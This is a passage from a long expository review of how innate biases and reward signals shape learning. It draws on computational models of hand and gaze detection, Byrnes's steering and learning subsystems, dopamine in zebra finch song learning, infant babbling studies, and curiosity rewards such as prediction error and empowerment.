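Human infants also learn early about things that don't stand out, such as hands, which are small, constantly change shape and seldom catch the eye by appearance alone. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a program that learned to find hands without anyone specifying what a hand was. The program relied on a detector for "mover" events, in which something moving reaches something stationary and changes it.

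The program needs no concept of a hand, or even of an object, to detect a mover event. It divides each video frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels. It records a mover event when a cell has been still for at least two seconds, motion enters and leaves it within a second, and the cell then stays still for another two seconds but looks different from before. A hand picking up a cup produces this sequence, but a person walking past usually doesn't, because the background looks the same afterwards.

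Ullman and colleagues used 30 black-and-white videos, about 65 minutes in all, of people walking, moving their hands and handling things. With each of several cues, they selected 2,500 image patches and counted how many contained a hand.

| Cue | Patches containing a hand |
|---|---|
| Patch looks like an object | 0.2% |
| Patch stands out visually | 0.5% |
| Patch has features typical of images of people | 1.8% |
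| Patch is moving | 16.8% |
| Patch contains a mover event | 64.7% |

The program then trained a hand detector on the mover patches, treating all of them as hands, although about a third were not. The detector was right 97% of the time when it reported a hand, but it found only 2% of the hands, mostly those gripping something. To find more, the program tracked each detected hand for up to two seconds and learned the new shapes it took. It also learned where hands tend to be in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. It could then learn new arm positions from hands it recognised by shape, and new hand shapes from arm positions it already knew. After three rounds it did almost as well as a version trained on hands that people had labelled.

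The program also used mover events to learn to tell where people were looking. People tend to look at an object as they reach for it, so at each mover event the program stored a picture of the person's face together with the direction from the face to the event. For a new face, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions, giving more weight to the closest matches. The researchers always tested it on someone who was not in the training videos. Its accuracy approached that of two adults who judged the same pictures.

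To test whether an infant could instead learn about hands by watching its own, Ullman and colleagues trained a detector on videos from cameras near two adults' heads. When it was used to find freely moving hands, only about 15% of its most confident detections were right, compared with 97% for the detector trained on mover events. Infants' own hands may be even less informative, though the researchers did not test that.

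Besides mover events, the program started with a ready-made face detector, a way of tracking motion and a method for linking hands to faces through the rest of the body. The people in the gaze videos sat at a table and moved objects as instructed. The study shows that a simple event can be enough to teach a program a difficult concept, but it is still conjecture that infants learn about hands this way. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether infants are born with a mover detector or acquire one early. They suggest showing infants a device that keeps moving objects and testing whether the infants come to expect hand-like behaviour from it.

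The program includes no reward, but it suggests an answer to Turner. Nobody could predict which visual features its hand detector would learn to use, but the detector's output was in a known place from the start. If an infant's brain trained a detector in this way, genes could connect a reward circuit to that output before the infant had learned to recognise hands.

### A learned predictor in front of the reward

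Byrnes proposes that the brain makes such connections on a large scale. He divides it into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem produces almost nothing useful at first and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem contains the innate evaluators and many reflexes, and changes much less. It has its own senses, including the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that can detect certain movements and shapes without help from the visual cortex.

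Fear of spiders is an example of how the two could work together. Suppose a small child's steering subsystem has an inherited detector for small, scuttling things, and triggers fear when one crosses the child's view. Years later, a friend says there is a spider on the back of the child's chair. The detector in the superior colliculus doesn't respond, because the spider is out of view. The child understands the sentence, but that understanding is in the learning subsystem, in a location that the genes could not have specified.

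Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one particular thing that the steering subsystem is about to do, such as trigger fear or tears. In the simplest version, the prediction p is a weighted sum of the active inputs:

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if that input is active and 0 if it isn't, and each w is the strength of that input's connection. The value y is 1 if the steering subsystem then produces fear and 0 if it doesn't. The strength of each active connection changes by α(y − p), where α is the learning rate.

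Suppose a predictor has two inputs, one for the concept of a spider and one for the kitchen, with both weights at 0 and a learning rate of α = 0.5. The child sees a spider in the kitchen and is frightened, so both weights rise to 0.5. On the next visit there is no spider. The predictor still predicts some fear, but the child isn't frightened, so the kitchen's weight falls to 0.25. After another fright and another quiet visit, the spider's weight is about 0.63 and the kitchen's is about 0.19. With more visits of both kinds, the spider's weight approaches 1 and the kitchen's approaches 0. The predictor comes to rely on the concept of a spider without the genes specifying where that concept is.

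The prediction then goes back to the steering subsystem, and genes can specify where in that subsystem the connection ends. When the friend mentions the spider, the concept becomes active, the predictor signals fear, and the steering subsystem can react to the sentence as though its innate detector, which responds only to scuttling, had fired. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the outside event determines the reward and the agent learns to predict it, whereas here the learned prediction helps determine the reward, so generalisation happens before the reward is computed.

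If the steering subsystem always followed the prediction, y would equal p, the error would be zero, and a false alarm would never fade. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem therefore sometimes follows the prediction and sometimes overrides it based on its own sensory input. A child who looks behind the chair and finds nothing should then be a little less afraid next time. The scheme depends on such checks happening often enough, which is more plausible for a fear of spiders than for a desire for colleagues' respect.

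Some evidence fits the division into learning and steering subsystems. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compare maps of the cell types across the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of cell types. Chen and Macosko argue that a learning system can grow by repeating the same units, whereas each inherited drive needs special machinery. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents' steering subsystems produced thirst, itching or nausea, and cases in which stimulating similar regions in people produced despair or shame.

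However, variety of cell types isn't evidence for Thought Assessors. Chen and Macosko's own example of a complicated inherited program is swallowing, which has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing and needn't involve reward. An essay in Asterisk magazine gives more relevant evidence from fruit flies. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, as one would expect if many predictors were learning from different signals. The essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but still describes his theory as far from validated in its details.

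Ordinary learned value would also explain much of what the theory explains. A child who has had bad experiences with spiders will avoid the chair whether the learned prediction feeds into the reward or merely anticipates it. To test the theory, experimenters would have to find a predictor for a specific reaction, show that the steering subsystem trains it, and show that switching it off removes the reaction to the spoken warning but not to a visible spider. Until someone does this, the fourth route remains a conjecture about brains, though a simple learning program can do each step. Byrnes's proposed social rewards would need further circuits and are even more conjectural.

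### Inherited values and inherited circuits

Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks this line of thought underrates what people inherit. He is criticising shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope and which holds that people build their values by learning from fairly crude inherited rewards. Miller objects that genes never have to locate anything in a finished brain. A genetic variant changes how the brain develops, and if the resulting animal does better, the variant spreads. Nobody can trace how genes build a hand or an immune system either, but we don't conclude that they don't build them. On his view, Turner is wrong to infer a limit on evolution from being unable to imagine how it would work.

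Miller also cites twin, adoption and genomic studies that find differences in many values, including political and religious ones, to be moderately heritable. Heritability often rises between childhood and adulthood, and Miller argues that it should fall if genes supplied only a few rewards at birth and experience shaped all other values.

Pope replied that the argument is about mechanism and implies no particular level of heritability. His rough guess was that genes account for about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Byrnes suggested that heritability rises with age because adults have had more chances to find the ideas, people and places that suit their inherited reward functions. A sheltered child might inherit a reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but never come across those ideas. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which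 is heritable even though natural selection is very unlikely to have built a circuit for algebra.

These replies work because heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that genetic differences account for. It doesn't measure whether the trait depends on inherited wiring. Genes plainly build feet, but the heritability of the number of feet is close to zero, because almost everyone is born with two and most people who have fewer lost one through accident or illness. Similarly, the heritability of political values, whether high or low, can't show whether anyone inherits a detector for political ideas.

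Miller has a stronger case about how much the genes supply. Byrnes objects to calling the inherited reward circuitry "crude", and guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of code. The variety of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Chen and Macosko present as support for Byrnes's division, also suggests that natural selection has specified these regions in great detail. Miller's example of the immune system, however, arguably fits Turner's view rather well, because genes build the machinery that produces antibodies but contain no description of future viruses.

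The fear of death shows how close the two positions can be. Miller notes that jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators from behind, and that animals have many other adaptations against starvation, infection and attack. People could also inherit a disgust at the smell of rotting flesh, a fear of heights and a startle at loud noises. Each needs only a sensory signal at a predictable place. Someone with all these reactions would be well protected against dying without having an inherited circuit that fired at the thought of death.

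Turner doubts that the successes Miller lists could reveal such a limit, and gives a hypothetical example. Suppose adult frogs learn to recognise a dangerous undercurrent with no consistent sensory cue. Natural selection might be unable to make frogs fear it from birth, however many it drowned. A biologist would see that frogs were well adapted to dozens of other dangers, and would have no reason to notice that this fear was missing.

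## How do reward signals shape babbling and birdsong?

A young male zebra finch learns one song by copying an adult male, often its father. Different males sing different songs, so a chick's genes can't specify the one it will hear. Nobody feeds the chick for singing well, and it keeps practising when it is alone. Even so, over about two months its quiet rambling turns into a close copy of the adult's song, so its brain must have some way to tell better attempts from worse. Researchers can record nearly every attempt and measure dopamine at the same time, so the finch is the best example so far of a reward signal observed while an animal learns a natural skill.

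The bird starts to babble around day 30 after hatching and has usually memorised the adult's song by about day 35. It refines its own song until about day 90, when the song settles into a fixed form. Leitão and Gahr (2024), in *Babbling opens the sensory phase for imitative vocal learning*, found that babbling, which looks like the start of practice, also sets off the memorising. The bird therefore doesn't finish memorising the song before it starts to practise.

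### Dopamine during practice

In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) followed six young male finches from day 61 to day 100. The birds had lived with their parents until about day 47 and then lived alone. The researchers implanted a sensor that glows when dopamine is present, and an optical fibre to pick up the glow, in each bird's Area X, the part of the basal ganglia that finches use for singing. The basal ganglia are deep brain structures that help select and learn movements. Area X gets its dopamine from the ventral tegmental area, as the mammalian reward circuit does.

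A finch's song is a fixed sequence of a few distinct sounds, called syllables. The six birds had 25 syllables between them. For every rendition of a syllable, the researchers computed 124 acoustic measurements, then calculated how far the rendition was from the version the same bird sang as an adult. They called a rendition good if it was closer to the adult version than the previous 11 renditions had been on average, and bad if it was further away.

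Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. These changes came about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. Responses to renditions of middling quality were in between, and differences in loudness did not explain the pattern.

Because the measure is relative, the same sound can be an improvement one week and a setback the next. Suppose a bird's recent attempts at a syllable have averaged 10 units from the adult version. An attempt 8 units away is then an improvement. Once the average has fallen to 5, another attempt 8 units away is a setback. A signal that measured only the match with the adult version would be the same both times.

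Kasdin and colleagues tested which kind of signal the dopamine resembled. If the bird's brain keeps a running expectation V of its own performance, and moves V a fraction α of the way towards the quality P of each new rendition, then the prediction error works out as

P(now) − αP(1 back) − α(1 − α)P(2 back) − α(1 − α)²P(3 back) − …

With α = 0.3, past renditions would have the weights in the middle column below.

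| Rendition | Weight if dopamine reflects a prediction error | Weight if it reflects only the match with the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 1 |
| 1 back | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 back | −0.21 | 0 |
| 3 back | −0.147 | 0 |

The dopamine recordings followed the first pattern. Dopamine was higher when the current rendition was better and lower when earlier renditions had been better, though the influence of earlier renditions faded with time. On average, the model predicted dopamine best when it included the previous 11 renditions. This is a reward prediction error based on the quality of the bird's own performance instead of a reward such as milk or sugar.

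Using the bird's adult song as the standard may be circular. If dopamine pushed the song in an arbitrary direction, the adult song would end up there, and dopamine would then look like a measure of quality. A second analysis by Kasdin and colleagues doesn't use a chosen standard. In blocks of 150 consecutive renditions, they found the acoustic change associated with the largest rise in dopamine, then checked how the song changed over the next 600 renditions on the same day. On average, it moved in the direction associated with more dopamine. Syllables with larger dopamine responses also tended to move further that way (r = 0.46, or about a fifth of the variation).

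When a syllable's development changed direction sharply, dopamine was correlated with the new direction and not with the old one. This makes it less likely that the earlier result came from a song that was already drifting in one direction without dopamine steering it. There was also some evidence that the birds were aiming at the song of the adult they were copying, called the tutor. While a young bird was adding an element of the tutor's syllable to its own, dopamine was higher after renditions that contained the element.

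These are still correlations, and Kasdin and colleagues say that proving causation would require switching dopamine on or off for particular syllables in young birds. Researchers have done experiments of that kind in adults. When they stimulated the dopamine fibres in Area X during higher-pitched renditions of a syllable, the birds began to sing it at a higher pitch. Disrupting the dopamine signal made it harder for birds to change their pitch.

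Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) report in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* that copying a song also requires dopamine signalling in the song part of a young bird's basal ganglia. They also found independently that dopamine tracks the quality of each rendition. Being necessary for learning doesn't show that a chemical carries a score of that quality, since song learning also needs acetylcholine, which didn't track quality. Acetylcholine helps to release dopamine whenever the bird sings, in response to signals from the areas that control singing. No single experiment has changed the score of one syllable in a young bird and shown that the song changes accordingly, so the case for dopamine as a teaching signal rests on several kinds of evidence.

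### Dopamine after the song is learned

Adult finches sing much the same song for the rest of their lives. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that the dopamine signal still matters after learning is over, at least at certain moments. Dopamine in Area X peaked near the start of each motif, the sequence of syllables that an adult repeats, which lasts about a second.

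Young birds didn't have this peak at first. Xiao and Roberts reanalysed Qi and colleagues' public recordings of 7,029 motifs from five birds aged 63 to 91 days. Early on, dopamine tended to peak near the end of the motif, and over the following weeks the peak moved towards the beginning. The theory of prediction errors predicts such a shift, like the spread of value from the milk back to the footsteps in the earlier example. Finishing the motif might be the finch's equivalent of the milk, although nobody has shown that finishing is what the bird's brain evaluates.

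To test whether the peak affects song, the researchers used light to suppress dopamine release in 17 adult males for a tenth of a second at a time while they sang. They did this during the first or last fifth of the motif in ten birds, and during the middle three-fifths in the other seven. By the end of the experiment, the song had clearly deteriorated in seven of the first group and one of the second. Four of the eight affected birds gradually dropped syllables, and some lost nearly everything they had learned as juveniles.

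The damage built up over days and was often worst after the light had stopped, which is odd for an error signal. In earlier work that changed dopamine in the middle of the motif, the song changed mostly during the treatment and recovered afterwards. Xiao and Roberts also boosted dopamine at the motif boundaries in five birds, but this had no consistent effect on the song. The boundary signal therefore seems to have a different function from the one that scores syllables, perhaps keeping the sequence together. The two groups were small, and the difference between them was only modestly significant (p = 0.036 on a one-sided test). If the result holds up, a learned skill can depend on a built-in signal long after learning has finished.

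### A built-in comparison with a learned target

Unlike a circuit that scores sweetness, a finch's evaluator has to compare each syllable with the tutor's song, which the bird learns only after hatching. So although the ability to make the comparison is presumably inborn, the bird has to learn what counts as a good result.

*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) proposes how this could develop. Researchers had usually assumed that one process stores the tutor's song and another compares the bird's singing with it. In the paper's computer model, a single circuit does both by learning to cancel the tutor's song.

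The circuit receives sound and a sequence of bursts from an area that controls singing, with each burst marking a moment of the song. While the young bird listens to its tutor, the connections in the circuit change so that each burst predicts the sound that usually comes with it, and the circuit subtracts this prediction from what the bird hears. After enough listening, the tutor's song produces very little activity in the circuit.

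Later, the bird itself sings while the clock runs as before. When its sounds match the tutor's, the prediction cancels them and the circuit stays quiet. Any mismatch leaves some activity, which is the error, so a better copy produces less activity. The circuit needs no separate signal that the tutor's song is good, because the score comes from trying to predict that song.

Gong and colleagues then checked whether an artificial agent could learn to sing from this error alone. For each syllable s, the agent has a usual sound μ(s) and an expected score V(s). It tries a sound a(s) that differs slightly from the usual one, and the circuit responds with an average activity of r̄. The agent then updates as follows:

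δ = −10r̄ − V(s)

μ(s) becomes μ(s) + αδ(a(s) − μ(s))

V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ

The reward is −10r̄, so it is never above zero. For simplicity, suppose a single number represents each sound. The agent's usual sound is 4, it expects a reward of −6, and α is 0.1. It tries 5, and the circuit's activity, r̄, is 0.4. The reward is −4, which is 2 better than expected, so the usual sound moves to 4 + 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 4.2. If the activity had been 0.8, the reward would have been −8, and the usual sound would have moved away from the attempt, to 3.8.

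The agent learned to produce good matches to real finch songs within 2,500 trials. Gong and colleagues built four versions of the circuit, each with learning in a different place. They compared these with recordings from an auditory region in adult finches. The experimenters had played bursts of noise over half the renditions of a syllable, and had also recorded the birds before and after deafening. The version that fitted the recordings best learned through its connections with inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. In another version, the agent learned only some of the syllables.

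The order of the two learning phases matters for the reward. The circuit first became more sensitive to errors in general, and its point of least activity settled on the tutor's song only later. When the researchers removed the part of the connections that held the memory of the song, this point moved closer to silence and the agent learned poorly. A circuit with the sensitivity but not the memory would reward something nearer to silence more than a faithful copy.

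Even in the fully trained circuit, a silent bird makes no errors, so by this measure it does as well as a bird that sings perfectly. The artificial agent can't exploit this because it has to produce a syllable on every trial. A real finch could stay quiet, so something else must make it sing. Researchers commonly suppose that singing is rewarding in itself, which would help, but the model doesn't include this reward.

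The model is also much simpler than a finch. It treats each syllable as a single unit and combines several auditory areas into one circuit, and the recordings behind it come from adults rather than from young birds memorising a song. It still shows that the inherited part could be small. Genes would need to supply the two inputs, a rule for changing the connections and a period in which to apply it, but no description of a song. Another way for genes to reward something the animal can't yet recognise, then, is to build a circuit that turns whatever the animal hears at the right age into a standard.

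With such a circuit, a bird would learn from a bad tutor as readily as from a good one. Fehér and colleagues (2009) tested this in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, starting with males whose songs were abnormal because they had grown up without hearing an adult male sing. Young birds tutored by these males copied the abnormal songs but changed some of their characteristics. The pupils later became tutors, and their own pupils made further changes in the same direction. Within three to four generations, the songs resembled ordinary zebra finch song.

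If pupils copied their tutors exactly, the abnormal song would have persisted, so the target can't be entirely learned. The inherited contribution may be weak in any one bird and still determine the eventual song. Suppose each pupil removes 40% of the difference between its tutor's song and ordinary song. The first pupil would still sound more like its tutor than like an ordinary finch, but after three generations only about a fifth of the original difference would be left.

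It isn't clear where this contribution comes from. The evaluator might score certain sounds a little higher whoever sings them. But a bird might also find some sounds easier to remember or produce, which wouldn't involve reward. Social life may also contribute, and *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages provide insights* argues that interaction between individuals, in addition to learning, should shape the structure of song. In the experiment by Fehér and colleagues, however, the songs changed both in a colony and in soundproof chambers that held one tutor and one pupil, so the changes didn't require a wider society.

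### Babbling and caregivers' replies

Kasdin and colleagues suggest that infants may learn to speak through a similar mechanism, since birds and mammals share the circuit between the ventral tegmental area and the basal ganglia. This is a reasonable guess, but no one has measured dopamine in a babbling infant. The finch experiments required a virus to carry the sensor into the brain and a fibre to read it, which rules them out for babies. The evidence about infants comes from behaviour, and most of it concerns other people's replies, a source of feedback that the lone finch lacks.

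In 2003, the psychologists Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West tested whether the timing of these replies matters. As Science News' *Babble Rousers* describes, 30 infants of about eight months first played with their mothers for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, half of the mothers had to respond to each sound their infant made by immediately smiling, moving closer and touching the infant, without speaking. The other mothers were told through headphones to do the same things, but usually not just after the infant made a sound. Both groups of infants therefore received smiles and touches, but only the first group's were contingent, meaning that they followed and depended on what the infant had just done.

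The first group's babbling became more mature almost at once. These infants produced substantially more syllables such as "da" and "gu" than before, and many lost their initial nasal tone. In a final ten minutes of unrestricted play, they still made more of these sounds than the other infants. The mothers had not spoken during the period of prompt replies, so the infants can't have been imitating them.

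Timing plausibly matters because the infant has to connect the response with the action that produced it. Keren‐Portnoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which six- to eight-month-old infants could turn on a display of light and sound by moving an arm. They learned less well when the display came one or two seconds late, and not at all when it came three seconds late. Infants may enjoy a smile just as much when it arrives at a random moment, but they can't learn much from it about a sound they made earlier.

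But a simple account of reward doesn't fully explain the 2003 result. Mothers were instructed to respond to their infant's sounds, whether mature or not. If every sound brought the same smile, the infants had a reason to make more sounds, but no obvious reason to make more mature ones. According to the Acoustical Society of America's *The birds and the babies*, adults respond more to strings of syllables than to single ones. By eight months, an infant may have learned from everyday life that well-formed sounds usually get more response, and may take a run of prompt replies as a sign that the effort is worthwhile. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

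Goldstein and his colleagues compared the infants with brown-headed cowbirds, whose young males improve their songs by attending to females' reactions, such as slight wing movements. The psychologist Michael Owren told Science News that infants and cowbirds might not share a mechanism. Only male cowbirds learn songs and only females instruct them, so the birds may rely on a specialised process. The behaviour is similar enough to make the comparison useful, but it doesn't show whether the same processes occur in the brain.

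Goldstein and Schwade (2008), in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, added speech to the replies. Some mothers answered their nine-and-a-half-month-old infants' babbling with a clear vowel, and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels, as *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes. The comparison groups heard recordings of a mother's responses at times unrelated to the babbling. Infants who were answered with vowels began to make more vowels of this kind, and those answered with words made more syllables with a consonant and a vowel. The comparison groups heard similar speech but didn't adopt its patterns.

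The infants copied the form of the speech rather than the particular sounds. After hearing a word built from consonants and vowels, an infant produced more sounds built that way, but not necessarily with the same consonants. A finch, by contrast, has to reproduce particular syllables. The infants' copying also makes it harder to tell what the prompt reply did. It might have rewarded vocalising, or it might have made the infant attend to the speech and learn more from it. The same ambiguity arose with the infants who learned a face only after sugar and eye contact.

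The evidence for the effect is also mixed. Keren-Portnoy and colleagues cite a study by Fagan and Doveikis that found no sign that adult speech makes babbling more mature. Their own experiment with coloured shapes also gave a weaker result than its main finding suggests. Infants who controlled the shapes made an average of 29 vocalisations in five minutes, compared with 24 for those who watched a replay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The case for learning depends on the change within the session. Of the 30 infants who controlled the shapes, 25 vocalised more in the second half than in the first, compared with 14 of the 29 controls. The researchers chose this comparison after looking at data from ten infants, but the result held when they excluded those ten.

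Infants also babble when nobody is answering. In everyday recordings, they make far more speech-like sounds in solitary play than in exchanges with adults, though the exchanges contain a larger share of the most advanced sounds. Caregivers' replies are therefore unlikely to be why infants babble at all, but they seem to influence which sounds infants make.

### When the replies stop

If infants vocalise partly because people respond, their vocalising should change when the responses stop. Researchers usually test this with the still-face procedure, in which an adult plays with an infant, then stops reacting and keeps a neutral face. Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation* reports an experiment in which a stranger played with infants for one minute and then kept a still face for two minutes. Two-month-olds babbled as much as before, but five-month-olds produced a burst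 of intense babbling and then fell quiet. Goldstein, who led the research, compares this to pressing a lift button repeatedly when the lift doesn't come.

The five-month-olds, apparently unlike the two-month-olds, had evidently come to expect strangers to respond to their voices. This expectation seems to come from experience, since infants whose caregivers responded more to their vocalisations also tended to show a larger burst. A larger study of mothers and infants, *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges*, found that infants in every group tested, from three months of age, spent more time vocalising during the still face. But they vocalised as much or more after their mothers started responding again, when an infant that was only trying to win back a response should have had less reason to continue.

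The simple learning rule predicts that infants will gradually vocalise less once the responses stop. This explains why they eventually fall silent, but not the burst of vocalising beforehand. Something has to make the infant try harder when a prediction fails, whether frustration or an active attempt to find out what has changed.

A still face also removes the smile, the voice and the movement at once, so the infants may have been reacting to an unpleasant sight rather than to the loss of control. To isolate control, experimenters can teach infants a new connection between a sound and a response and then break it. Venditti and colleagues did this with 64 infants of seven to eight months, who received a recorded vowel and something to look at whenever they vocalised. After 20 minutes of this, the infants vocalised more when the responses stopped. *Infants and Mobiles* (2026) reproduces the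 pattern with a simulated infant whose activity depends on how much difference its own actions make. However, the modellers scaled the output to match the infants' vocalisation rates, so the fit only modestly supports their explanation.

Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, used a toy monkey that moved its head and repeated whatever sound the infant made. Thirty infants of five to six months sat facing it for about three minutes, with no adult in sight, until a hidden experimenter switched it off. While the monkey was on, the infants' vocalisations increased by about 5% every 15 seconds. This suggests that they learned that their sounds made the monkey respond, but the increase was no longer significant when the researchers left out the first 15 seconds, and the study had no comparison group with a monkey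 that responded at random.

When the monkey stopped, the infants' vocalisations appeared to rise and then fall, but the pattern was not statistically significant. The researchers had excluded 24 infants who became too upset to continue, and these may have included some who cared most about the monkey. Three minutes may also have been too short for the infants to form a firm expectation, since infants in the experiment by Venditti and colleagues had 20 minutes.

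## What does curiosity add, and when does it mislead?

Infants make most of their speech-like sounds when nobody is answering, and they walk most when nobody is playing with them. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) reports that infants of 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour in a playroom, or about one fall every 140 steps. The psychologist Karen Adolph told Popular Science that infants of this age took about 4,000 steps an hour when their caregiver wasn't playing with them. Falls seem to have little effect on infants. Watanabe (2020), in *Common Ground*, reports from a lecture by Adolph that in 91% of falls neither the baby nor the caregiver reacts, and that the baby usually resumes what it was doing within two seconds.

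Rewards for outcomes such as food, comfort or a toy can explain some of this walking. New walkers went farther and faster than experienced crawlers and fell about as often, which Adolph and her colleagues think may be why skilled crawlers start walking. But that assumes going farther has some value. If toys were the reward, walks should usually end at toys. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors* describes an experiment in which infants mostly stopped in the middle of the floor, and often came across objects only after they had set off. The paper's own data fit the toy explanation better, because infants' behaviour became more directed at targets as they learned to move around.

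Infants who wander could still find toys by chance and come to value walking as a result. But an infant who walked only for toys should soon learn to go straight to them. Many researchers therefore suppose that infants also have intrinsic rewards, which are for their own learning, novelty or control rather than for an outcome such as food. "Curiosity" covers several such rewards, which would lead to different behaviour.

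### Four rewards for exploring

An agent earns a novelty reward when it finds something it has not met before. *A conceptual framework for learning to listen by reward* (2026) defines one for a simulated agent that searches a room for sounds. The agent gets 1 for coming close to a sound source not yet on its list of found sources, and −0.1 for any other step, so it can't earn more by staying next to the first source. The rule is modelled on how quickly toddlers move on to new things. The first trial had only one source at a time, so it didn't test the search for further ones.

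We would expect an infant rewarded for novelty to leave each toy for the next, and to lose interest in walking, since a step is hardly new after two thousand others in the same hour. Counting every slightly different step as new would keep walking rewarding, but it would also make every arrangement of dust on the floor rewarding.

A prediction-error reward is larger the worse the agent's prediction of an event turns out to be:

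r = (what happened − what the agent predicted)²

The error here is in predicting events, whereas a reward prediction error is in predicting the amount of reward. An infant with this reward should seek out whatever it can't yet predict and lose interest once it can. That would explain a lot of practice at walking, since a beginner can't tell how each step will turn out. But some things never become predictable. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) explains that random noise, such as television static, can hold the attention of an agent of this kind. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

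Suppose an infant can watch either a toy that always lights up (1) or a dot of static that is white (1) or black (0) at random. The infant first predicts 0.5 for both. Its prediction for the toy rises by 0.1 each time the toy lights up. For the static, 0.5 remains the best prediction, and the squared error is 0.25 whichever colour appears.

| Look | Error for the toy | Error for the static | Fall in error for the toy | Fall in error for the static |
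|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |

From the second look onwards, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward from static than from the toy. Better learning makes the problem worse, because once the agent has learned everything it can, only the noise still produces prediction errors.

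The last two columns show a learning-progress reward:

r = previous error − current error

Under this rule, the infant gets no reward from static. It gets a reward from the toy until it has learned the toy, and then it should look for something else to learn. An infant with this reward should therefore prefer activities a little beyond its present ability, and avoid both what it has mastered and what it can't learn.

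Progress is hard to measure. The infant has to try an activity before it can know how fast it will improve, and because its errors go up and down by chance, it has to average over many attempts. A run of lucky guesses about static could look like progress for a while. The reward also gives the infant no reason to keep using a skill it has perfected.

Empowerment is the information that an agent's actions carry about what follows:

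I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Yiu and colleagues compare a light switch with a dimmer dial. If the agent uses all positions equally often, the difference between H(O) and H(O | A) is 1 bit for a switch with two positions and 3 bits for a dial with eight. It would be 0 for a dial that set the brightness at random, and also for television static.

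An infant rewarded for empowerment should vary its actions and prefer objects that respond differently to each one. But empowerment is very hard to calculate exactly outside simple settings, so an infant could at best approximate it. The reward also gives an infant little reason to watch things it can't affect, such as clouds. Yiu and colleagues would extend the idea to other people's actions and their effects, which would at least give the infant a reason to watch people.

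### Kicking and keeping still

Sloan and colleagues tested 16 infants aged three to four months. When an experimenter set a mobile moving, the infants' foot movement fell by 34%. After the researchers connected one of each infant's legs to the mobile with a ribbon, the infants alternated between bouts of movement and stillness, typically about 3.2 and 2.3 seconds long. An infant who simply enjoyed seeing the mobile move should have kicked as steadily as it could. Vigorous kicking came later. The connected foot travelled 6.4 metres in the first minute and 10.1 metres in each infant's most active minute.

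Yiu and colleagues interpret the alternation as a search for empowerment. If an infant kicked all the time and the mobile always moved, H(O) would be 0, and so would the empowerment. If the infant kicked half the time and the mobile moved only then, the infant's actions would carry 1 bit of information about the mobile's movement. On this view, the infant gives up some of the pleasure of watching the mobile move to find out whether staying still makes a difference.

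Sloan and colleagues' own description suggests a simpler explanation for the alternation. The infants froze when the mobile moved. Since it moved only when they did, freezing soon stopped it, and then they started moving again. This loop would produce the alternation without any reward for information. The alternation is therefore evidence against simple reward-seeking, but not strong evidence for empowerment.

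The infants also moved just as much after the researchers removed the ribbon, which Sloan and colleagues take as a further challenge to the idea that the mobile reinforces kicking. But this phase lasted only about a minute and a half on average, and a learned value takes time to fade.

Older experiments that Yiu and colleagues review give better evidence for a reward from control. Infants learned to turn their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to switch on lights or move a mobile. They kept doing this after they had mostly stopped looking at the result, except for a brief glance to check that it had worked. If the sight itself were the reward, they should have kept watching. They also smiled and cooed when the display depended on their movements, but not when it ran independently of them.

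Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2025) note in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* that recent studies have found the basic effect harder to demonstrate than early experiments suggested, and that infants reliably single out the connected limb only from about five or six months. Younger infants may just move more overall.

Yiu and colleagues also tested empowerment more directly, in 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines that turned one star into another. One always produced the same size, one produced sizes that matched the slot used, and one produced sizes at random. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the one with varied but controllable results. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59% of the adults still chose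 that machine, but only 31% of the children did, about the rate expected from guessing.

This doesn't fit the theory well, because a reward for control should matter most during play. The children had already seen each machine work nine times, so they may have had little left to learn about the controllable one. That explanation fits learning progress better than empowerment, because the machine still offered the most control after the children understood it.

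### Looking at what can be learned

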